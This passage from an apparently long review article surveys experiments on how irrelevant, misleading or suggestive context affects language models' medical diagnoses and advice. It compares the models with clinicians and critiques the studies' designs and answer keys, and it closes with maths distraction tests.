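Developers often try to make medical models more reliable through retrieval, which means finding relevant passages in a trusted source and adding them to the question. Vishwanath and colleagues tested retrieval on the original questions, without distractors, so they did not find out whether it protects a model from distractors. They nevertheless state in their abstract that retrieval did not change the effect of distraction.

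Retrieval can itself be a distraction. Adding the most similar paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, produced changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Models that lost more accuracy from the textbook paragraph also tended to lose more from the jokes and bystanders, though the correlation was weak. In six models, using a lower-ranked match instead of the closest one made no significant difference. A paragraph on the right general subject may still be irrelevant because it doesn't help distinguish between the four possible answers.

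Training on medical material did not reliably help either. Only three of the 29 models were open models with extra medical training, and they lost 9 to 10 points on average, about as much as the general ones. Two of them, Meerkat and UltraMedical, started from the same version of Meta's Llama. Meerkat was significantly more robust than that version, while UltraMedical appeared slightly less robust. Even Meerkat's advantage looks small, since in tests by Hong and colleagues it lost 9.1 points on MedDistractQA, compared with 10.3 for a general Llama model of the same size.

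This is not very surprising, because most of the errors do not come from a lack of medical knowledge. The models had answered the same questions correctly before the irrelevant material was added. More medical training does not necessarily teach a model to ignore a stranger's blood sugar when assessing a patient.

### Nine changes to a patient's message

In *The Medium is the Message* (June 2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed how patients expressed medical facts without changing the facts. They used 61 messages from fictional cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically. They made nine changes to each. Two swapped or removed references to gender, two made the patient sound uncertain or dramatic, and five altered only punctuation, spelling, spacing or capital letters.

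Four models then answered the patients: OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a smaller medical model. Newer models have long since replaced all four. The smaller Llama model also recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

The models answered each message three times, and the researchers corrected for the noise floor by subtracting the rate at which advice changed between repeated runs on the original message. Panda and colleagues did not make this correction in their psychiatric audit. The table gives the results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points above the noise floor, averaged over the four models.

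| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Spelling mistakes | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Gourabathina and colleagues summarise the first column as a shift of about 7% to 9%. Advice on seeing a clinician or using a medical resource changed less, by about 3 points on average.

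The second column shows that the advice shifted towards less care. If both columns are shares of all cases, then on average more than half of the extra changes were from other advice to managing at home, and with lower-case letters nearly all of them were. The researchers also compared the advice with clinicians' answers, which were available for most of the messages, and found that the models wrongly told patients to manage at home about 4 points more often. The models' overall accuracy did not change, so other advice must have improved.

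The results therefore seem to combine instability with a smaller consistent bias. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret them as general brittleness and do not claim that a particular change will reliably push advice in one direction.

### The gap between women and men

The altered messages also affected women and men differently. After most of the alterations, the models' advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly discouraged women from going. With extra spaces in the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women. The advice on managing at home often changed more for men overall, although women were still more likely to be wrongly advised to manage at home.

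These comparisons do not isolate the effect of gender, because the women and men in the data had different complaints and wrote different messages. The gender swap avoids this problem by presenting the same case with both genders. It changed advice by 7.8 points, barely more than spelling mistakes did, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Lower-case text led to as many extra patients being sent home as the gender swap did. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that swapping a patient's gender changed a model's exam answers about as often as harmless rewording did.

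The researchers also removed every reference to gender and asked each model to guess whether the patient was a man or a woman. The advice differed between patients guessed to be men and those guessed to be women in much the same way as it did between actual men and women. Models may therefore be reacting to features of the writing that they associate with women, which remain even when references to gender are removed.

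The team also applied seven of the nine changes to 1,333 cases that required a diagnosis. Each change lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The average loss was nearly the same in multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient (7.6 points) as with written cases (7.5 points), although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation.

### Whether a patient's wording is evidence

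A patient's tone may be relevant to a diagnosis. A patient who writes "I think I may have had a fever" has given weaker evidence of a fever than one who writes "I had a fever of 39 degrees", and a doctor should treat the two messages differently. Dramatic language could be more common among people in severe pain, which would give it a likelihood ratio above 1 for serious illness, but it could equally be more common among people who worry a great deal about minor symptoms. This experiment did not test which is true, so the correct response to dramatic language is unknown.

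How the researchers changed the tone adds to the doubt. They had the smaller Llama model rewrite the messages, and the dramatic versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. The team checked the rewrites by hand, but a rewrite that much longer can easily make a symptom sound more severe or less clear. The two changes of tone also altered the models' advice most often, as one would expect if they affected the evidence as well as the style.

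The changes to typing are a cleaner test because putting a message into capitals with a simple rule, or adding spaces, cannot add a symptom or make one less certain. These changes might reveal something about the writer, such as age or skill with a keyboard, but any connection with the right treatment must be weak. They still changed the advice on managing at home by 5 to 7 points. That is the safest estimate of how unstable these four models were. The higher figures for uncertain and dramatic patients are an upper limit on the additional error that tone caused.

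### Old reports beside a new X-ray

Hospital software increasingly retrieves a patient's earlier records automatically, and many of them concern other complaints. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such records accompany a chest X-ray. The researchers used 1,000 real X-rays, half normal and half showing exactly one of five abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They asked eight models that accept images and text whether each X-ray was abnormal, then added up to five invented reports dated 3 to 12 months earlier.

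| Model | Accuracy with no earlier reports | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Adding reports turned at most 1.2% of the correct X-ray judgments by Google's Gemini 3 Pro into errors, and at most 2.8% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. The figure reached 18% for LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, and 21% for another, Janus-Pro. Medical training again did not guarantee robustness, since the added reports harmed the performance of the newer version of Google's medical model MedGemma much more than that of the older one.

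Four of the five reports were irrelevant, describing the brain, the abdomen, a wrist and a knee, but the fifth described an earlier chest X-ray. That report was real evidence, because an enlarged heart seldom returns to normal within a few months. It was therefore reasonable for a model to give it some weight, and part of the loss with all five reports may come from this report.

The design also makes it hard to identify the type of error. The researchers wrote every report to contradict the correct answer, so abnormal X-rays came with normal reports and normal X-rays with abnormal ones. Accuracy could therefore fall because a model treats a healthy knee as a sign of healthy lungs (overweighting) or because the extra text weakens the influence of the current X-ray (dilution). Testing reports that agreed with the correct answer would separate the two, because overweighting would then raise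 accuracy and dilution would not.

Restrepo and colleagues found clearer evidence of instability when they put the same question in four different formats, such as a consultation request and a checklist. They measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the experiment with earlier reports, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 and GPT-5 scored 0.95, but LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.23.

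### Text that contradicts the image

The X-ray study's most dramatic results come from a separate experiment that tested conflicting evidence, not irrelevant evidence. The researchers replaced an X-ray's accompanying text with text from another patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the image. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.83 to 0.17. When the researchers replaced the image and kept the text, both models still scored 0.82 against the original diagnosis, so they had clearly followed the text.

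How unreasonable that was depends on where the correct answers came from. The study uses CheXpert labels, which a program extracts from the radiologist's written report, so a model given that report has the source of the answer. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text given to the models in one place as the radiologist's findings and in another as the patient's history and the reason for the scan. The results suggest that it included findings, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.83 with the text alone, the same as with text and image together, but 0.67 and 0.68 with the image alone.

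On those figures, text that is right 83% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 4.9, and an image reading that is right 67% of the time has one of about 2. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, the odds favour the text by about 2.4 to 1. A model that always followed the text would score 0.83 with matching text and 0.17 with swapped text, almost exactly the observed scores. The models gave more weight to the text, which they read more accurately than the images, but the researchers had made the text wrong by swapping it.

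This does not make the behaviour safe. Records do get attached to the wrong patient, and a radiologist who saw a report of fluid around the lungs beside a clear X-ray would suspect a mistake. The models could only answer yes or no, so they could not report the mismatch. But telling them to give the image priority over the text made no meaningful difference, so such an instruction would give a hospital little protection.

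### Cases revealed one finding at a time

Doctors usually learn about a case gradually and have to decide when they know enough to make a diagnosis. MedEVM, introduced in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tests language models on that decision. It contains 1,050 cases from published medical reports, each divided into about 26 findings. The model is given ten possible diagnoses and receives the findings one by one. After each finding, it can wait or submit a diagnosis, which is final. Three language models independently marked the point at which the findings were first enough to single out one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. On average, that point came after 21 findings.

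The team tested nine models, mostly recent open ones. They added either a repeat of an earlier finding or an irrelevant remark, such as "The weather is sunny today," at various points in a case. Neither addition contained anything new about the patient. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model.

That range comes from comparing two kinds of useless text, so it does not show how much a remark about the weather matters compared with no remark at all. A later experiment with five models measured the effect of adding irrelevant text. The addition changed the final outcome in 8.5% of cases for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and in 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating or paraphrasing a finding changed about as many. Outcomes count as different if the model submits a diagnosis in one version of a case but not in the other.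 This probably explains part of the figure for Opus 4.8, which on its own left 60% of cases unanswered.

The similar rates for irrelevant, repeated and paraphrased text suggest that the models' outputs are unstable. If the models were treating remarks about the weather as evidence, those remarks should have had a different effect from a repeated blood test. Each addition also gives the model another occasion to decide, which could by itself trigger a diagnosis. The instructions stated that every message would contain new clinical evidence, so the models had some reason to treat the weather as relevant. Feng and colleagues do not report how often outcomes changed when they ran an identical case twice, so some of these changes may be random variation.

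Changing which letter stood for which diagnosis altered 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. The letters carry no medical information, so this is a clear case of instability.

### Changing the order of the evidence

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the findings that came before the decisive one, which changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. These figures exaggerate the error because many models submitted a diagnosis early. A model that stops after ten findings has read different findings in each version and may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

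The fairer comparison uses only cases in which the model waited in both versions until it had received the same set of findings. Outcomes then differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases for eight of the nine models. The ninth, a small model that nearly always answered too early, left only seven cases to compare. The models gave the ten diagnoses almost the same probabilities in both versions, so the order seems to have affected when they answered more than how likely they rated each diagnosis.

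Step-by-step reasoning made models more likely to diagnose too early. With reasoning switched on, seven models submitted a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 94% to 99.7% of cases, and six of the seven became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's early diagnoses rose from 25% of cases to 97%, while its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. In single-question tests, by contrast, reasoning models were the most resistant to MedDistractQA's distractors, and reasoning made GPT-4.1 steadier in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

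The researchers separately tested *misleading* findings, which are real evidence for a wrong diagnosis. In one case, an X-ray had shown dye passing from a woman's fallopian tube into her bowel, which meant there was an abnormal connection between the two. The added finding was an inflamed cervix, which she might well have had too, but it does not explain the dye. Across 318 cases, models ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, by 4 to 18 points, when the finding added after the decisive evidence was strongly rather than weakly misleading. New evidence can justify some change in confidence, but a finding that leaves the decisive evidence intact should not reverse the diagnosis. All nine models overweighted the misleading findings.

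### Removing the distracting sentence

One approach to preventing errors from irrelevant sentences is to have a model rewrite the case without them before answering. The model has to identify these sentences itself, because nobody marks them in advance. Hong and colleagues found that the approach worked only when the rewrite omitted the distractor. When the rewrite kept it, accuracy on their hardest questions improved by less than a point.

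The team's own method, EXCISE, blocks the most influential sentence if it fits poorly with the rest of the case. It measures influence by blocking each sentence in turn and recording how much the leading answer's advantage over the runner-up shrinks. In the one model where the team compared the two, deleting the sentence gave nearly the same accuracy as blocking it.

The check on fit is essential because the most influential sentence in an ordinary question is often the key clinical finding. When the researchers omitted it, accuracy on questions without distractors fell by 8 to 10 points instead of about 2.

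EXCISE gained only 5.0 to 10.7 points on MedDistractQA, where the distractors did less damage than the team's own. Based on these figures, the gains outweigh the losses only if distractors appear in more than about 13%, 17% or 30% of cases, depending on which of the three tested models is used. Nobody has measured how often real consultations contain a remark that points to a particular wrong diagnosis.

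EXCISE runs the model about 25 times for each question and takes 18 to 20 times as long as a direct answer, although that is still less than a second. It works only on multiple-choice questions and has trouble with distractors that resemble clinical evidence. The check let through remarks about relatives' health more often than jokes, perhaps because family history is a normal part of a medical case.

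### Checking the evidence before a diagnosis

With MedEVM, Feng and colleagues instead left the irrelevant text in place and controlled when the model could commit to a diagnosis. In a preliminary experiment, they ignored every diagnosis a model submitted before the evidence was sufficient and let the model continue. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points in the cases where models had originally answered too early. A hospital could not do this, because it would need to know in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

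Their practical version is a program, or "harness", that surrounds an unmodified model. It keeps a complete list of the findings so far and searches a library, compiled from other case reports, for facts that distinguish the competing diagnoses. The model then either waits or proposes a diagnosis. If it proposes one, the program calls the same model again to review whether the findings rule out the alternatives, and the model must quote the passages that support its verdict. The program submits the diagnosis only if it passes this review and the quotations match the record word for word.

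| Model | Correct without harness | Correct with harness | Outcomes changed by irrelevant text, without harness | Outcomes changed by irrelevant text, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% | 75.6% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% | 68.4% | 27.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 62.9% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 18.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% | 85.3% | 30.6% | 3.1% |

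The harness also reduced the share of outcomes affected by shuffling the findings, from 28.5–44.5% to 0.9–4.5%. These are the largest stability improvements in any of these experiments, and they did not require access to the models' internals.

Checking the evidence is only part of the explanation. In tests on 200 cases, removing the library lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, while removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9. Random pages from the library raised accuracy by only about 1 point over no pages, so the choice of reference material mattered a great deal. This may help explain why textbook paragraphs did so little for the models that Vishwanath and colleagues tested, since a passage can resemble the case without helping to decide between the possible answers.

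Most of Opus 4.8's large gain came from two simple changes. Without the harness, it kept waiting until the findings ran out. Showing it only its two most recent actions and changing its reply format raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 75.0% on the 200 cases, without the library or the review. The complete harness raised it to 86.5%. The other four models gained little or nothing from these two changes together, so their improvement came mainly from the library and the review. The researchers did not measure how much each component contributed to stability, as opposed to accuracy.

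The review can also be too strict. On a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the model has all the information from the start, every model did better with the library alone than with the library and the review. Opus 4.8 scored 77.6% without the review and 69.8% with it. The review is useful for preventing hasty answers when more evidence is coming, but on these questions withholding an answer counts as an error.

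## Experiments with one suggestive detail: models compared with clinicians

Jokes about wrong diagnoses and remarks about the weather are useless to a doctor. A recent trip, a job or a relative's illness is harder to dismiss, because it suggests a particular disease and is occasionally the key to the case. A cue is a detail of this kind that is only weak evidence for the disease it suggests. Dilution pulls a judgment back towards the starting estimate, whereas a cue can push it away from that estimate, far enough to change the answer.

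### The same case with and without a cue

In 2026, researchers at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York gave language models and clinicians cases containing suggestive details. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, by Nadkarni and Omar, describes the 100 "case families" the team wrote, each with two versions of one case. In one family, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days, and the correct answer is an upper respiratory tract infection. The second version adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria.

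Both versions offered the same four diagnoses: the correct one, the wrong one suggested by the cue, and two other plausible ones. So malaria was on the list whether or not the case mentioned Nigeria. Physicians on the team checked the cases against prevalence data and guidelines, and revised or removed any in which the cue plausibly made the suggested diagnosis correct.

The 47 clinician participants were 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in specialist training, 8 medical students and 2 people in other clinical roles. Each answered 24 questions, half with a cue, drawn from 21 of the 100 case families. The 22 models answered questions from all 100 families, with the options in four different orders. Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made up a "frontier" group of the strongest models available in June 2026. The instructions were to give the single most probable diagnosis.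 The table covers the 21 families used for both clinicians and models.

| Group | Chose the suggested wrong diagnosis, no cue | Chose it, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

Every model chose the suggested diagnosis more often than the average clinician did. The rates ranged from 53.6% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google. The models also chose it more often than the clinicians in each of the 21 families, so a few odd cases cannot account for the gap.

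The cue drew the models' answers towards one wrong diagnosis, while their other wrong answers fell from about 8% to 3%. Among clinicians, other wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%, so the extra detail seems to have caused some general confusion as well as pointing them to the wrong disease.

### How large is the effect?

The clinicians' average depends a lot on who took part. With a cue, 41% of answers from the 26 participants in the United States were the suggested diagnosis, compared with 13% from the 17 in Israel. Senior doctors chose it more often (29%) than doctors in training (16%). These subgroups are small, and Nadkarni and Omar treat them as exploratory. Excluding the students lowers the overall figure only to 25.0%. Half of the clinicians' correct answers to cases with a cue took nine seconds or less, far less time than a consultation.

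The choice of cases matters even more. Across all 100 families, the cue raised the rate at which the frontier models chose the suggested diagnosis from 22.6% to 50.7%. This is a rise of 28 percentage points, compared with 59 in the 21 shared families. The published confidence interval for the gap between models and clinicians, 50 to 65 points, accounts for variation in the selection of clinicians and models but not of cases.

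These totals imply that in the other 79 families the frontier models gave the official answer only about 56% of the time even without a cue. Either those cases are much harder or some of the official answers are debatable. Independent clinicians chose the official answer in 86% of cases without a cue in the 21 shared families, which supports the answer key for those families, but they did not see the other 79.

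### Telling the models what to weigh

The team also ran all 100 families with two other sets of instructions. One told the model to prioritise base rates (how common each disease is) and the whole presentation, and not to treat vivid details as decisive "unless they materially change the probability". The other told it to avoid missing rare or serious diseases and to give substantial weight to unusual exposures. The table gives the frontier models' results.

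| Instruction | Suggested diagnosis, no cue | Suggested diagnosis, with cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Stress base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% |
| Stress rare dangers | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% |

The base-rate instruction cut the effect of the cue from 28 points to 10. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with it, answering correctly 74.8% of the time without a cue and 75.0% with one. Hong and colleagues had found that a general warning about irrelevant information made almost no difference. The Mount Sinai instruction was much more specific. It named travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation, the kinds of detail the team used as cues.

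The team had removed every case in which the cue made the suggested diagnosis correct, so a model that ignored all travel history would have scored well. It is therefore hard to tell whether the instruction improved the models' judgment or led them to discount a category of facts. Testing the same instruction on patients whose travel history does determine the diagnosis would distinguish the two.

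The instruction about rare dangers made the models choose the suggested diagnosis about 20 points more often, whether or not the case contained a cue. The effect of the cue grew only from 28 points to 31. The 73.5% figure is not clearly a failure, because the models were told to favour rare and serious diseases and then lost marks for doing so.

### Answering without reasoning

Nadkarni and Omar report that the team switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model so that all would run under the same settings. A hospital using one of the frontier models could leave reasoning on, so the 59.4% figure may not apply to it.

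Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how reasoning would change the result. Reasoning models resisted distracting sentences best but often diagnosed too early when findings arrived one at a time. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) analyzed the written reasoning of 17 models and found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations. Anchoring, or fixing on an early impression, was the most frequent cognitive bias. Models that reason can evidently still fixate, but those cases contained no planted cue, so the 8.8% is not comparable with the Mount Sinai figures.

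### Is a trip to Nigeria irrelevant?

The Nigeria example has a deeper problem, because the trip is very strong evidence of malaria by its likelihood ratio. If 1 in 10,000 young men with a fever has malaria in a city where mosquitoes do not spread it, and 1 in 5 of those just back from West Africa has it, the trip multiplies the odds by about 2,500. A common virus may still be more probable because malaria was so unlikely to begin with, but a doctor who hears about the trip should greatly raise the estimated probability of malaria.

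The figure of 1 in 5 is realistic. In *Falciparum malaria as a cause of fever in adult travellers*, Nic Fhogartaigh, Hughes and colleagues studied a British walk-in clinic for returned travellers. Of 1,497 patients with a fever or a history of fever after visiting sub-Saharan Africa (excluding South Africa), 19.4% had malaria.

Other clinics have found far more malaria. In *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*, Mendelson, Han and colleagues (2014) found that 69% of patients with a feverish illness from Western Africa had malaria, based on records from an international network of travel clinics. The network recorded 1,809 cases of malaria from that region and only 124 upper respiratory infections. These numbers exaggerate the risk for an ordinary patient, because people with a cold seldom go to a specialist in tropical medicine. But *Imported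 diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* reports a similar imbalance at a less specialised service, with 38 cases of malaria and 10 of influenza among travellers back from sub-Saharan Africa.

The young man's cough makes a respiratory infection more likely but hardly excludes malaria. The British government's *Malaria migrant health guide* lists all three of his symptoms, fever, muscle pain and cough, among the possible features of malaria. The timing fits too. His fever began about two days after he got home, and the most dangerous type of malaria usually appears 6 to 30 days after infection, according to *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler* (Huits, Hamer and Libman, 2026), a chapter of the US health agency's handbook on travel medicine. The official answer is therefore plausible for a general practice but doubtful for a travel clinic.

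Nadkarni and Omar reply to this kind of objection that each comparison uses two versions of the same case, so it does not depend on how common any diagnosis is. That is true of the size of the change, but whether the change is a mistake depends on how common the diagnoses are among patients with the cue. If malaria were the more likely diagnosis, the models that switched to it would have been right and most of the clinicians wrong.

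This dispute affects some case families more than others. A relative's illness or a patient's job will rarely shift the odds as much as a trip to a region with malaria, and the models responded more than clinicians to all 21 cues. The comparison is good evidence that models react more strongly than clinicians to a suggestive detail, at least when reasoning is off, but weaker evidence about how much of that reaction is overweighting.

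### The most probable diagnosis and the one to test for

The doctor should test for malaria even if a virus is the more likely cause of the fever. Huits and colleagues advise ruling out malaria in every patient who develops a fever after returning from an area where it is endemic, because the most dangerous type can quickly become fatal. TravelHealthPro's *UK malaria cases in returned travellers and updated guidelines* requires an urgent blood test with a same-day result.

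Doctors can justify this with the threshold model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that, under this model, a disease needs neither testing nor treatment if its probability is below a "test threshold", and a doctor can treat it without further tests if its probability is above a "treatment threshold". The doctor should test if the probability is between the two. The thresholds vary by disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

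Suppose the traveller has a 60% chance of a common virus, a 20% chance of malaria and a 20% chance of something else. The harms below are invented and in arbitrary units, and the harm of a test includes its cost and inconvenience.

| | Common virus | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 20% |
| Harm if the doctor misses it | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm without a test | 0.6 | 200 |
| Harm of the test | 1 | 1 |

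If the malaria test detects 95% of cases, it reduces the expected harm from 200 to 10, at a cost of 1. A perfect test for the virus could save only 0.6 and would also cost 1, so it is not worth doing, although the virus is three times as probable. Testing for malaria breaks even when

probability × 0.95 × 1,000 = 1

which gives a probability of about 0.1%, or 1 in 950. False alarms raise this threshold somewhat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives the full calculation, which includes the consequences of treating people who do not have the disease.

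A good doctor would therefore name a virus as the most probable diagnosis and order a malaria test. The Mount Sinai format allowed only the diagnosis. A tool that replied "upper respiratory tract infection" and never mentioned malaria would be scored as fully correct, and a doctor who relied on it might send a dangerously ill man home. The base-rate instruction could make this error more likely, but the experiment did not measure whether a model would still recommend the test. Asking for both the most probable diagnosis and any disease that the doctor must rule out would show whether a tool confuses the two.

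Caution is nevertheless a poor explanation for most of the answers in the experiment. In the 157 cases where clinicians chose the diagnosis that the cue suggested, the recorded reason was that they had anchored on a detail in 96, that they had judged the diagnosis most probable in 52, and that they were ruling out something serious in only 2.

The team also searched 500 of the models' explanations for key phrases, in cases with a cue and neutral instructions. Only 2.6% used phrases about risk, while 39.8% used the cue to argue for the suggested diagnosis. The search was crude, since it also found "mentions" of the cue in 6% of explanations for cases that had none, and a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer. Still, both groups appear to have misjudged what was probable more often than they acted out of caution.

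### An earlier comparison with confirmed diagnoses

One way to avoid the dispute over the answer key is to use real patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, gave ChatGPT cases from five earlier experiments on doctors in training. The model had to produce a diagnosis without a list of options.

In one of these experiments, researchers added distracting details to the cases. A patient with stomach cancer, for example, was described as a smoker who took anti-inflammatory painkillers and whose father had had a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer. The 72 doctors' accuracy fell from 54% to 39% when the details came at the beginning of the case and to 44% when they came at the end. The accuracy of the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT fell from 58% to 25% and 34%, respectively. ChatGPT lost a little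 over twice as much accuracy as the doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ratio was similar in the larger Mount Sinai comparison, at about 2.5 for all models and 1.9 for the frontier ones.

A confirmed diagnosis does not entirely settle the matter either, because painkillers of this type cause ulcers. An ulcer may have been a sensible first guess for a patient who turned out to have cancer.

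Two other results show that ChatGPT was not always more easily misled than the doctors. Seeing a similar-looking case beforehand lowered the doctors' accuracy by about 15 points but did not change ChatGPT's. When a case described the patient as aggressive or distrustful, which suggests no particular disease, both became less accurate. ChatGPT's answers were apparently affected by whatever was in the patient's story, but not by what came before it.

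### Misleading context after a correct answer

In a real conversation, a suggestive detail may arrive after the model has answered. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedQA-Followup, a test built from 1,273 licensing-exam questions. A model answered the ordinary question and then received a follow-up message. In the most damaging versions, the message contained four to ten sentences that GPT-4.1 wrote in support of the second most likely option. The text had to be medically accurate and could not contradict the correct answer.

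| Model | First answer correct | Correct after misleading context | Correct after the same kind of text, presented as retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 29.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 49.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 35.9% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 37.2% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 20.7% | 24.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4's final score of 13.5% is well below chance, so the text must have steered it towards particular wrong answers. The passages contained no new information about the patient, only arguments for one option, so a reader who already knew the medicine should have changed few answers, if any.

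Being questioned was enough to cause some of the decline. Manczak and colleagues also sent neutral messages in which they only asked the model to reconsider. Four of the models lost at most about 3 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 69.6% when asked to check its assumptions. It was running without its reasoning mode. A colleague's stated opinion also swayed it easily but hardly affected GPT-4.1.

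GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 77.8% when the added context supported a diagnosis that was not among the answer options. The model could not choose that diagnosis, so the context must have weakened the case for the correct option or made the model's answer less stable.

Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading input much better in a single question than in a follow-up. Their results support this for plain suggestions of a wrong answer, at least in Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 89.3% when the suggestions were in the question and 48.6% when they came later. The comparison is less clear for the long misleading passages, because the corresponding single-question tests used different material. A persuasive paragraph written for a specific wrong answer might do about as much harm in the original question as in a follow-up.

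### Patients who have already decided what is wrong

Patients often supply the suggestion themselves. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o mini play patients in the same 1,273 exam cases. Ordinary patients described the case accurately, while biased patients believed in a wrong diagnosis and emphasised the facts that fitted it, though they still mentioned those that did not. After three rounds of conversation, the model chose from the exam's four options.

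The scores of six models fell by 7 to 39 percentage points when the patient was biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, GPT-4o from 82.3% to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. All six models are old. A seventh, OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%.

Across the six models, 47% to 81% of errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief, and it would attract extra errors anyway. The 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo is still hard to explain unless the patient's belief influenced the model's answers.

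The researchers describe their patients as an extreme case, since real people hold such beliefs less firmly and may change their minds. The patients in the study were also never right about what was wrong with them, as real patients sometimes are, so a model could not score worse for being too dismissive.

Instructions helped less here than at Mount Sinai. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points, but telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six models worse.

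Zuo and colleagues had more success when one model talked to the patient and o1-mini then made the diagnosis from the transcript. With biased patients, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models. Accuracy with ordinary patients rose as well, so much of the improvement came from o1-mini being better at medicine.

Dividing the work between two models also passed on part of the patient's bias. With a biased patient, o1-mini lost 2 points when it held the conversation itself, but 5 to 15 points when it read a conversation that another model had held. With GPT-4o asking the questions, o1-mini lost 12 points, more than the 8.5 that GPT-4o lost when it made the diagnosis alone.

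## Experiments in mathematics, law, hiring and finance

Problems in mathematics and logic avoid most of the disputes over correct answers that complicate the medical experiments, where doctors can disagree about whether a trip to Nigeria justifies a diagnosis of malaria. A number that the solution to a math problem never uses is certainly irrelevant. However, these problems are also less like the work of a real decision-support tool. In law, hiring and lending, researchers have to rely on legal rules or matched pairs of cases to establish what a tool should ignore.

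### Five small kiwis

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence, such as one giving a neighbour's shoe size, to each of 100 school maths problems that models of the time could solve. When it wrote out its steps, Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 95.0% of the original problems but 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on a different topic.

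Much of this loss came from inconsistent answers. Running Codex 20 times on each problem and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy on the altered problems to 88.1%. Voting corrects errors that vary between attempts, but not a wrong answer that Codex gives consistently. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information helped less, raising accuracy to 77.8%.

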